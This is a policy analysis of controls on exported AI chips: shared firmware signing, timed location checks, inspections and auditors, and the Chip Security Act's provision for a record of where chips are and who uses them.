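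Nora Ammann and Dalrymple made the case to US policymakers in a 2025 paper for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They recommend a three-year public programme, costing around $30 million, to build a prototype that industry could then develop. They want the design to be open so that independent experts can look for back doors. They also include a secure way to update the firmware, but don't say who would sign the updates.

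### Who may sign a new rule

On today's chips, the manufacturer usually signs the firmware. CNAS would let either the manufacturer or a regulator renew licences. O'Gara and colleagues assign renewal to a "regulatory authority", though they list joint licensing by several parties as a subject for further research. The FlexHEG reports leave the choice open. According to Petrie and colleagues, the power to set rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner "up to a quorum of states". The earlier *flex HEGs memo* (2024) already called for "multilateral" control of the firmware with periodic updates.

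Several parties can share this control through a threshold signature. Suppose the United States, China, the European Union, a bloc of smaller countries and the manufacturer each hold a signing key, and any three of the five can approve new firmware. This prevents any two parties from changing the rules on their own, while still letting four parties proceed if the fifth objects. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, each supporter signs the hash of the new firmware. The guarantee processor calculates the hash itself and checks the signatures against its list of five public keys. It ignores duplicates and signatures from unlisted keys, and accepts the update once it has counted three valid signatures.

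Cryptographers usually use "threshold signature" more specifically, for a scheme in which the parties hold shares of one key that none of them knows in full and together produce a single signature. In a toy version, the key is 40, and the dealer who sets up the scheme hides it in the formula 40 + 5x + 2x². The five parties receive the values for x = 1 to 5, which are 47, 58, 73, 92 and 115. Any three points determine a curve of this kind, so three shares are enough to work out the key but two are not.

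Let signing mean multiplying the hash by the key. If the hash of an update is 6, the correct signature is 240. Each party multiplies its own share by 6, and a fixed recipe combines the results. For parties 1, 2 and 3 the recipe gives

3 × 282 − 3 × 348 + 438 = 240,

and for parties 2, 3 and 4 it gives

6 × 348 − 8 × 438 + 3 × 552 = 240.

Nobody reveals a share, and the signature is the same whoever signs. This toy example is not secure, because anyone can divide 240 by 6 to find the key. Real schemes use operations that nobody knows how to reverse. In many of them, the finished signature also does not show which three parties produced it. Petrie and Aarne's separate signatures take up more space, but they identify the signers, which matters if someone later has to be held responsible for a bad update.

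An update could also change the list of signers or the number of signatures required. Any three parties could then remove the other two, unless such changes needed more signatures than ordinary updates. Petrie and Aarne allow for different thresholds for different kinds of update.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that major states would accept a system in which others could outvote them. A majority could, for example, approve a rule that slows down the type of chip a rival uses. If an update needs k of n votes, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, but that leaves the others with exactly the k votes they need.) Their basic design therefore requires every member of a small group of states or blocs to sign each new set of rules.

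### Secret signatures

Shared control of the keys does not produce a shared record of what the key holders have signed. Aarne and Petrie point out that, under shared control, one state could extract concessions from all the others by refusing to sign the next version of the firmware, because chips stop working when their firmware expires. To prevent this, a smaller number of states, perhaps a majority or even just one, could be allowed to extend the life of the current version.

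Suppose that every state signs stricter rules in March, after new evidence of danger, and that one signature is enough to extend the old rules. One government installs the new rules where others can see, but secretly signs an extension of the old ones for some of its data centres. The chips there accept the extension and cannot detect that stricter rules exist. The other governments share control of the new rules, but they have no record that would reveal the extension.

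Requiring three signatures out of five makes this harder but still possible, because only one party has to sign both of two conflicting updates, as with corrupt witnesses in a split view. For example, the United States, the European Union and the manufacturer could sign one update in public, while the manufacturer, China and the bloc of smaller countries secretly signed another that conflicts with it.

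Petrie and Aarne think that proving someone did not sign an update would probably require evidence from every device that contains the private key.

Aarne and Petrie consider three remedies. An extension could require more signatures, but then a smaller group could refuse to sign until the others met its demands. Chips could report which firmware they run, but a government could claim that some had been lost in transit and move them to a secret data centre. Or each state could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that puts a serial number on everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of this third remedy to further research. If a state's published signatures were numbered 11, 12 and 14, the others would know to ask about number 13. This would work only if the state had no copy of the key outside the device.

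An append-only log would address the problem more directly. Chips could refuse any update or extension that came without an inclusion proof and a root hash signed by witnesses in several countries. Both would fit in the same file as the update, so even a chip without an internet connection could check them. A government could still sign an extension, but it would have to record the extension in a log that the other governments could read.

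Petrie and Aarne come close to this idea when they discuss how to stop a company from splitting a large training run into several smaller ones. The company could show that data entering a run is not the fresh output of another run by pointing to the data's hash in the history of a public blockchain, which is an append-only record with many custodians. They do not suggest recording signed updates this way. FlexHEG is the only design compared here that offers shared control, and none of the designs includes a shared record.

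| Design | Who signs | Shared control of signing | Shared record of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Manufacturer or regulator | No | None described |
| RAND's licensing, as described by O’Gara and colleagues | Licence provider | Left to further research | None described |
| IFP | Not stated | Not stated | None described |
| FlexHEG, as described by Aarne and Petrie | Usually several states | Yes | None, but serial numbers might reveal gaps |

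### Objections and replies

A government that can switch off chips in other countries might do so for reasons unrelated to smuggling. O'Gara and colleagues warn of overreach if regulators have too much information about chips and too much power to restrict them. CNAS replies that governable chips need neither secret monitoring nor back doors, since the owner would make claims about the chip's use and others would only check them. This addresses the fear of spying well, but is less convincing about being cut off, because an operating licence is meant to let the provider stop the chip. In another paper, CNAS (2024) accepts that security hardware can be undesirable, and contrasts Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects the user's privacy, with a US National Security Agency device that had a built-in back door.

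Aarne and Petrie would limit the power to switch off chips by having each chip accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that it would stop only if all of them refused. But a single state could then keep smuggled chips running, and without a shared record the others might not find out. Another safeguard would be a guaranteed minimum of computing, enough for small groups of chips, that no later rule could take away. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build into early versions, and they add that nobody could repair a security flaw in the permanent part without the users' cooperation.

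The controls could also create new security holes. Aarne and Petrie worry about a software flaw that would let one country free large numbers of its chips from the rules at once, while its rivals' chips remained restricted. CNAS proposes that a US government agency pay outsiders to find flaws, and that the security module then force owners to install the fixes. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device and following the majority, although they note that a single compromised processor might then be able to sabotage the chip. Forced updates are also risky, since a thief with enough signing keys could send harmful firmware to every chip. A three-of-five rule reduces this risk because the thief would need three keys.

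The hardest objection to answer is that someone could physically attack the chip, because the person who has it may be the one its controls are meant to restrain. For example, an attacker can make the chip accept unauthorized firmware by disturbing its voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature. An attacker who extracts the device key can use any computer to sign reports as that chip.

CNAS replies that the protection needed depends on the setting. Where inspectors can visit, it may be enough for tampering to leave permanent marks. CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate security in 18 months to four years. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under the US standard for security hardware. No one had publicly broken any of them, but Petrie and Aarne did not know how well the devices would resist an attack by a government.

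An attacker could also tamper with devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices past the other checks, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. For 100 compromised devices it would be only 10 per cent, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful AI model. They therefore propose combining sampling with cameras, resident inspectors and random assignment of devices to customers. A more recent survey by Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, supports this approach, finding that no single technique gives enough protection.

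Even a secure design would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the controls into all leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. CNAS suggested starting sooner, with firmware updates that add a simple operating licence to chips bound for countries where smuggling is likely.

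## Checking where exported chips are

A chip that can sign messages with a device key can also show roughly where it is, without new hardware, because messages take time to travel. Brass and Aarne developed this idea for AI chips in a 2024 report for IAPS, adapting existing methods for checking where cloud companies store their customers' data. Two assessments from 2026 compare this approach with inspections, video calls, paperwork and other ways of keeping track of exported chips. Most of the proposals describe the checks in detail but leave open who should keep the results.

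### From a reply time to a distance

A timed check needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. Suppose a Japanese company has bought chip 2218 for a data centre in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka.

1. The landmark picks a random number, notes the time and sends the number to the chip. This message is called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends back the signature.
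3. The landmark notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The landmark converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number is random, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance and send it from a computer nearer Osaka. No other computer can answer in place of chip 2218, because only that chip has its device key. The landmark does all the timing, so the chip doesn't need a reliable clock.

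Most AI chips cannot run this exchange alone, according to an anonymous design that builds on IAPS's report. The server's ordinary processor would handle the messages, and it should pass on only what the AI chip has signed. If the processor could copy the device key, it could answer from another location.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The message has to go there and back, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

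D = 200 × t / 2 = 100t km

from the landmark. A round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km. It may be much closer, because internet messages take detours and wait in queues. Brass and Aarne give the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km between two places 7,500 km apart. Every such delay makes a chip look further away than it is, and none can make it look nearer.

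Brass and Aarne applied the formula to real network delays between Osaka and two other cities. In one case the chip is in Tokyo, as its owner claims. In the other, the owner has resold it to a company in Shanghai.

| Where the chip is | Round trip to Osaka | Greatest possible distance | Could it be in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | No |
| Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | Yes |

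Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so a reply from there could not arrive through fibre in less than 13.6 ms. The Tokyo chip's reply is fast enough to rule Shanghai out. The slow reply in the second row is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the chip is in Shanghai, since a chip in Tokyo with a poor connection might also take 48 ms.

Some replies are too slow to narrow down a chip's location. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 ms on average, longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. By the formula, a chip with a 356 ms delay could be up to 35,600 km from the landmark, which covers the whole Earth, since no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart.

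The figure of 200 km per millisecond assumes that the reply travels through fibre. A radio or laser link could be faster, so a cautious regulator might use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The limit for the chip in Tokyo would then be 1,400 km. A circle of that radius includes part of north-eastern China, so an honest owner would fail the check. Brass and Aarne expect that honest owners would often fail under the stricter figure, perhaps more than half the time. Placing landmarks closer to the chips would reduce these failures.

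### Countries, cities and buildings

Timed checks work best for showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country. North America, Africa and western Europe would probably need only a few landmarks each, because they are far from China and Russia. In eastern Europe and much of Asia, each large city might need its own. A landmark in Seoul would have to receive a reply within 6 ms to rule out the Chinese city of Qingdao, about 600 km away. A landmark in Gdańsk would need a reply within 1 ms to rule out Kaliningrad, about 100 km away in Russia.

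Identifying a building this way is impractical. To place a chip within 1 km, the landmark would have to receive a reply within a hundredth of a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. If signing takes 1 ms, the chip looks 100 km further away. A timed check would therefore not detect a sale from an owner in Singapore to a company across the street.

Supporters regard this lack of precision as good for privacy. Tao Burga of IFP, interviewed in Mulligan's *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), argued that a check reveals nothing about what a customer does with a chip, "not even where exactly the chip is". Critics object to the same limitation. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by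 an intermediary with ties to China. A timed check could not distinguish these cases, because the chip's location is the same in both, but it would still catch a chip that had left Singapore for Shenzhen.

Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip has to be where all their circles overlap. In the unsigned design, each landmark takes about 20 measurements and keeps the fastest, because delays can only lengthen a round trip. It converts that time into a distance using a curve based on how long messages take between the landmarks themselves. About 95 per cent of those measurements fall within the curve. The resulting circles are smaller than those based on the speed of light, but some honest measurements will fall outside the curve, so the design compares results over hours or days before it treats a chip as suspicious. The design cites experiments that located computers to within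 about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

### Ways to defeat a timed check

An owner who wants to hide a chip's location can delay its replies so long that the chip could be almost anywhere. Mulligan points out that a result covering half the globe would itself look suspicious. Brass and Aarne suggest a fixed time limit, after which the check fails whatever the reason for the delay. An unusually fast private connection is harder to deal with. Its signals cannot travel faster than light in fibre, but they can make the chip seem closer than it is to a system that expects ordinary internet delays.

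A corrupt landmark could report false times. Someone who extracted a device key could answer from any computer. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel try to remove this weakness by identifying each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. In small tests, their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

How much this matters depends on the chips' owner. Brass and Aarne expect an imperfect check to deter companies that fear being caught cheating, and probably also shell companies that would spend heavily to cheat but need to keep it secret. A government that doesn't mind being caught could defeat the check, but it would have to build and maintain the means to do so, and it might sometimes make a mistake. Brass and Aarne compare the check to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through.

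### Two assessments from 2026

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, first published by IAPS in August 2026) describes ten kinds of check that could start within about a year. The checks establish whether a chip is where it should be (end-location), whether the buyer is legitimate (end-user), or whether the customer is using the computing power for something forbidden (end-use). Avellar and Grunewald prefer methods in which companies do much of the work, because BIS has too little money and outdated technology. For each method, they suggest who could do it and rate how reliably it would detect a violation.

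| Method | Who could do it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| **End location** | | |
| Tracing export documents | BIS, exporter or auditor | Low |
| On-site inspection | BIS or auditor | High |
| Video from fixed cameras | BIS or auditor | Medium |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | BIS or auditor | Medium |
| Recalling random chips by post | BIS, with auditors able to draw the sample | High |
| Timed check | Chipmaker runs the landmarks, exporter or user starts the check | High |
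| **End user** | | |
| Stricter screening of customers | Exporter, auditor or screening service | Medium |
| Audit of that screening | Auditor, with BIS reviewing risky cases | Medium |
| **End use** | | |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Auditor | Low |
| Audit of computing power sold by cloud companies | Cloud company reports to BIS or auditor | Medium |

A high rating means state-linked buyers, shell companies and smuggling brokers would all find the method hard to evade. Avellar and Grunewald say the ratings are their own judgement and do not come from tests. They recommend combining methods, with timed checks running continuously and inspectors visiting when something looks wrong. A chip cannot answer a timed check until someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so a smuggler who diverts chips from a warehouse would not trigger a failed check, although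 the missing responses might eventually attract attention.

Avellar and Grunewald also warn against relying too much on inspections of declared sites, which can miss a secret stockpile. They cite the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, considers five groups of methods: physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on a chip's network connections, and timed checks. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview that a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed checks met all four requirements. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. Satellite positioning, for instance, is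 precise to a few metres in good conditions, but Brass and Aarne note that its signals are easy to fake and may not reach a chip inside a data centre.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods that passed. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks. The researchers still see serious limitations in timed checks and recommend adding physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results. They think BIS should at first let companies choose any method that meets the four requirements. They expect location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise told Tavenner it is "unknowable" how much smuggling this would deter.

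The two assessments disagree about inspections by post, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly as on-site visits and CSET considers insecure. Avellar and Grunewald adopt CNAS's 2023 idea of having owners post chips to a US government office, with a deadline of 24 to 48 hours. Staff would have to recognise a replica, or a different chip with the right serial number attached. CSET's doubts seem justified if staff only look at the chip and read its label. Staff could be more confident if they also switched the chip on and checked its device key, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest for on-site inspections.

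Recalls might also be more disruptive than CNAS expected. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced only about nine in every 2,000 a year, whereas CNAS estimated 100. At the centre's rate, one extra removal would add 11 per cent to the work instead of 1 per cent, which is still a small burden.

### Inspections by accredited auditors

In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure for on-site inspections, the company first sends its export licence, a plan of the racks, shipping records and a list of serial numbers. Inspectors then visit, check a random sample of chips against the list, photograph them and write a report. A defendant in the dummy-server case allegedly impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection, so inspectors should also check the identity of everyone who shows them around. They should test whether the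 equipment works and look for signs that someone has moved the labels.

Inspectors need a reliable list to compare the chips with. BIS knows the quantities and customers from licence applications and export filings, but these show what a company has received over time, not what it has now. BIS already requires some foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year in exchange for easier access to chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending this requirement to other owners.

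BIS has few staff to check exported goods. Grunewald writes in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that in 2026 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and carried out about 1,500 checks a year worldwide on goods of every kind. Grunewald and Aarne propose that private auditors do most of the checking. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalise those who did not carry them out. Importers of certain goods would have to hire an auditor, either as a condition of a licence or in return for not needing a licence. The auditors might be accounting firms, companies that already test and certify products, or new specialists.

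Grunewald and Aarne estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visit large sites more often. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 an inspection. Ten million chips would require 8,400 inspections a year, more than five times as many checks as BIS now performs on all goods. BIS would need a team of 6 to 14 people to supervise the programme.

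The cost of a timed check depends mainly on the number of landmarks. Brass and Aarne thought that several dozen would be enough to show that chips were outside restricted countries, and that the whole system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They very tentatively estimated that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 36 servers would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years.

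Avellar and Grunewald, citing Brass and Aarne, give figures well above the estimates in the 2024 report: up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The landmark budget would pay for 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 a year each. Mulligan reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, so part of the difference may come from aiming for precise locations everywhere instead of only ruling out a few countries.

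A network of landmarks costs about the same however many chips use it, while the cost of inspections grows with the number of chips. The annual costs would be equal at somewhere between one and five million chips, based on Avellar and Grunewald's figures for landmarks and Grunewald's for inspections, and inspections would be cheaper below that number. CSET's simulations favoured timed checks in every scenario, so CSET presumably assumed more expensive inspections, cheaper landmarks or different rates of detection. Either way, the sums are small for this market. Grunewald puts the annual cost of inspections at 0.005 per cent of the price of the chips.

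The weakness of private auditing is that the importer pays the auditor. An auditor who reports missing chips may lose a client, and an importer can look for a less thorough one. BIS's power to withdraw accreditation is a deterrent only if BIS can find out what the auditor saw.

### Statements from exporters

The cheapest check is to ask the exporter about the customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose that, before a sale to a high-risk customer, the exporter collect the customer's ownership details, planned use and data-centre addresses, and compare the names with US sanctions and export-control lists. The exporter would then send BIS a form, through a new online compliance platform, stating that it had done this and resolved any warning signs.

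A form like this shows what the exporter claimed on a certain date, not where the chips went afterwards, and an exporter who doesn't want to know about a problem can avoid asking. But the form makes a false statement easier to punish, and BIS can compare it with other records. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, the platform would match the forms against export licences and shipping records and flag any large customer whose form was missing.

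The shipping records are useful for this comparison because BIS doesn't control them alone. Exporters file them through a government system that the Census Bureau and US Customs and Border Protection can also read. If a BIS employee deleted an exporter's form, the shipping record would still be in that system, and the platform would flag the form as missing. But it would look as if the exporter had never sent the form. The exporter could prove otherwise only with a signed receipt, which the plan does not include.

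### Who keeps the result

Suppose the Osaka landmark has tested chip 2218 and found that it could be in China, and someone then bribes the landmark's operator to make the chip look as if it is still in Tokyo. The chip's signature protects only part of the result.

| Entry | Original | Altered | Would the chip's signature expose the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 2218 | 2219 | Yes |
| Challenge | 58113 | 60402 | Yes |
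| Round trip | 48.48 ms | 9.33 ms | No |
| Greatest distance | 4,848 km | 933 km | No |

The signature proves that chip 2218 answered the challenge, but the only evidence of how long it took is the landmark's own record. If the landmark signed the time as well, a hacker without the landmark's key could not alter it undetected, but the landmark's operator could still change the time and sign the new version.

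The unsigned design comes closest to solving this. Its landmarks' distance estimates are "cryptographically signed and shared with other landmarks", and the calculation still works if some landmarks are corrupt or broken. If different organisations ran the landmarks and kept the estimates they received, they could compare their signed copies to detect whether one of them had changed an old estimate. The design recommends spreading the landmarks across several providers, but it doesn't require the landmarks to keep the estimates, and a single company could rent all the servers.

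A check that the chip never answered is even easier to hide. A chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no signature, so the only evidence of the failure is the landmark's record that it sent a challenge and got no reply. If someone deletes that record, nobody can tell that the check took place unless they knew it was due. Repeating the check later would not show whether the chip answered the first time.

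Brass and Aarne don't discuss how to store results. They leave open whether chipmakers or a government agency should do the checking, and what oversight the checker would need. Avellar and Grunewald would have chipmakers set up the landmarks, which can "verify chip pings and record results". BIS would periodically ask exporters or users to start a check, so it could notice a missing result if it kept a list of its requests. But it would have no independent way to tell whether a result it received was accurate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which defends the Chip Security Act against its critics, presents company control as a protection against government surveillance: "The data stays with companies unless there's a problem to report." The company would then decide what counts as a problem, and BIS would never see the results the company dismissed.

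Avellar and Grunewald propose putting inspection photographs in an "online database managed by BIS to store the results of inspections" and sending the final report to the compliance platform. For video walkthroughs, the camera would add signed timestamps to the footage. A signature on the footage itself would expose later editing, but no signature can show that a whole recording was deleted. Checks on recalled chips would depend on a new central registry of serial numbers and owners, which Avellar and Grunewald recommend as "a single source of truth". The registry would help BIS find contradictions between companies' reports, but nobody would hold a second registry to check it against.

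| Check | Who would hold the result | Who could expose an erased failure |
|---|---|---|
| Timed check | Operator of the landmarks | BIS, if it had kept its request |
| Inspection by BIS | BIS | Probably nobody outside BIS |
| Inspection by an auditor | BIS, and probably the auditor | Either, by comparing copies |
| Recalled chip | BIS | Probably nobody outside BIS |
| Exporter's statement | BIS and the exporter | Either, if the exporter had kept a copy |

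The inspected company also knows what happened, but a company that has failed an inspection has no reason to complain if the result disappears. An honest auditor therefore helps by keeping a second record of the result, as well as by providing a second check. This benefit depends on which inspections auditors report to BIS. Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors upload a report on every inspection, so BIS could notice a missing one. In Grunewald's summary of the auditor proposal, the auditor reports to BIS if it finds evidence of a violation, so BIS could not distinguish an auditor who hid a violation from one who found nothing.

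None of the three proposals (Brass and Aarne's, Avellar and Grunewald's, and the unsigned design) sets a minimum period for keeping results, proposes an append-only log, or requires an independent party to hold copies. Avellar and Grunewald's platform would control who can see the results, but they mention outside access only for accredited auditors, who might need to consult confidential shipping data.

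### BIS's record of its own inspections

BIS already records its checks abroad in a database called IMS-R, whose recent history is not encouraging. The database holds the results of post-shipment verifications, in which an officer visits a foreign customer to see whether exported goods are where they should be. A specialist rates each result as favourable, unfavourable or unverified, and a supervisor closes the case. The specialist should put the customer on a watch list if the rating is unfavourable or unverified, and an unfavourable rating should also lead to an investigation.

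The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined the 642 verifications listed for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The verifications covered goods of all kinds and amounted to about one in 14,600 exports. The auditors found that 99 were still open, including 23 that BIS had never carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year, although specialists are supposed to submit results within 5 or 10 days. In 13 cases, BIS had not put Chinese parties with bad results on the watch list, and in five it had not started the preliminary investigation that its rules require.

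BIS's managers learned of the problem from the auditors. IMS-R cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors have to open the cases one by one. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and plans to replace its computer systems. It also added the parties to the watch list, opened investigations or did both.

The audit found neglect and reported no tampering. But managers who had not noticed an unfinished check for years would be unlikely to notice a deleted one. The auditors could find the 99 open cases because the entries were still in IMS-R. They also took their list of 642 verifications from IMS-R, so if someone had deleted a case before the audit, the auditors would probably have counted 641 and not known that one was missing.

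## The Chip Security Act and its record of exported chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require location checks or other safeguards for advanced AI chips sold abroad. It would also allow the department to keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would probably hold the record. Lawmakers have rewritten most of the bill since May 2025 but have changed the record clause very little. No published version requires Commerce to keep the record, or to protect it from alteration if it does.

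### The bill as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (S. 1705) on 8 May 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name (H.R. 3447) with seven other sponsors from both parties. Both bills contain the same record clause. They define covered chips by their codes on the US list of export-controlled goods, including 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers built around them.

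Section 4(a) contains the main duties. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, Commerce would have to require every covered chip to have a location verification mechanism before it is exported or transferred abroad. Licence holders would have to report promptly to BIS if they had credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the licence application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with.

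Section 4(b) gives Commerce a year to study further mechanisms. These include ways to change how a smuggled chip works and "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing. If Commerce found any of them appropriate, it would have to require them within another two years.

Under section 4(c), Commerce "may" verify the ownership and location of exported chips, keep a record of covered chips that includes "the location and current end-user of each such product", and require licence holders to supply the information it needs for the record. In a statute, "may" grants a power rather than imposing a duty, so Commerce could obey the whole law without ever starting the record, which has no deadline, unlike the location checks.

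### What an entry would contain

The clause leaves Commerce to decide how an entry would identify a chip, whether by serial number, device key or something else, and what counts as one entry. A "product" can be a chip or a whole computer, so a server with eight GPUs might appear as one entry or as eight. If it appeared as one, a smuggler could replace some of the GPUs with cheaper ones and the entry would still look correct.

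Commerce may check who owns a chip, but the record would name the end-user. These may differ when a cloud company owns the chip and its customers run programs on it. The bill doesn't define "end-user", so Commerce would have to decide whether to record the company or its customers.

The word "current" matters most for detecting alterations, because it means the clause requires only the latest entry for each chip. Suppose the record places chip 5307 in Johor, Malaysia, with company A. In March, A sells it to company B in Jakarta, and Commerce updates the entry. In May, investigators find the chip in Shenzhen and want to know when it left A. If Commerce replaced A's name with B's, the record no longer shows this, even though everyone acted honestly. Commerce could keep the old entries, but the clause doesn't require it to, so a dishonest change could pass for an ordinary update.

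### Tampering with a chip and tampering with the record

The bill's several references to tampering all concern chips and the mechanisms that protect them. Licence holders must report efforts to "disable, spoof, manipulate, mislead or circumvent" a mechanism. If a data-centre employee in Johor feeds false replies to a location check, the exporter must tell BIS once it has credible information that this happened. The rule doesn't apply if a BIS employee changes a chip's location in the record from Shenzhen to Johor, because nobody has tampered with the chip or its mechanism. Extending the rule to the record would achieve little by itself, because the duty to report falls on exporters, who have no right to see the record.

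Under section 4(b), Commerce must study how easily someone could defeat each mechanism and what it would cost to do so on a large scale. The bill doesn't require a similar study of the record either.

Under other federal laws, agencies need approval to destroy government records, and an official who falsifies or destroys records in his or her custody can go to prison. But someone has to discover the offence first, and the bill does nothing to make discovery more likely. It does not require a second copy, an outside audit or a minimum period for keeping entries, and it has no rule on how to mark a correction.

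### Four acceptable mechanisms

In July 2025 a replacement text circulated in the House. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) (ANS stands for "amendment in the nature of a substitute") gave Commerce a year to impose the checks instead of 180 days. It also gave examples of acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips should be;
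- periodic certifications by a US company or its subsidiary that it can account for all its chips, if it keeps them under continuous and secure control;
- timed checks by a trusted landmark server;
- any other mechanism that Commerce finds can verify location with significant confidence.

The four would give Commerce very different material for a record. A timed check produces a signed reply from an individual chip, an inventory produces a list, and a certification may produce only one sentence. An American cloud company with 20,000 chips in Singapore could certify that it had all of them, and the only list of them would be the company's own.

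The draft also stated that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, location checks built into the hardware, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. It added "falsify" to the list of reportable tampering. Because audits and certifications now counted as mechanisms, a company that learned of a forged inventory would arguably have to report it. This brings the bill closer to protecting the information that goes into the record, but not the record itself. The record clause kept its May wording.

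### A drafter's question

Someone in the House noticed that the clause was vague. On 29 August 2025, Huizenga's staff or the House's drafters prepared the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a version of the Act for that year's defence bill. It is a discussion draft, with unresolved wording in brackets. After the duty to supply information for a record, it gives two bracketed alternatives, a record of the export or transfer and a record of the licence or application. A note below reads, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

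The answer affects how easily anyone could detect a change.

| Record of | What an entry shows | What Commerce does when the chip is resold abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip | Its location and current end-user | Updates the entry |
| Each export or transfer | Who sent the chip to whom, and when | Adds an entry |
| Each licence or application | What the exporter asked for | Nothing, unless the sale needs a new licence |

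A record of transfers keeps old entries as new ones are added, so an append-only log would suit it. A record of licences shows where chips were supposed to go. Later drafts dropped the brackets and kept the list of chips with their latest location and user.

### The committee's version

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. Either way, the bill had broad support. A week earlier, prosecutors had announced an indictment accusing a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which made the bill seem more urgent.

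*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text at length. That text kept the one-year deadline but required a mechanism to show whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", rather than verify where the chip was. A later version defines such a destination as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country Commerce names.

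The narrower test suits timed checks. A company passes once a check has ruled out every destination of concern, but the check doesn't supply the chip's location or end-user, which the record is supposed to contain. Commerce would have to get both from the company's own statements.

The reporting rule changed in a similar way. Suppose an exporter learns that its customer in Singapore has sold 50 chips to another Singaporean company without permission. Under the 2025 bill, the exporter would have had to tell BIS that the chips had a new user. The committee's rule, as Rehman quotes it, requires a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern. These chips would pass that check, and the record could still list the old user. The new rule is stricter about chips that stop responding. The exporter must report them after a reasonable time for repairs,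 even if it has no information about what happened to them.

The record itself, now in section 6(c), remained optional.

### Ten employees and no database

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at BIS, costing $12 million from 2026 to 2031. These employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, would finish the regulations, process licence applications, find unlicensed exporters and write reports for Congress.

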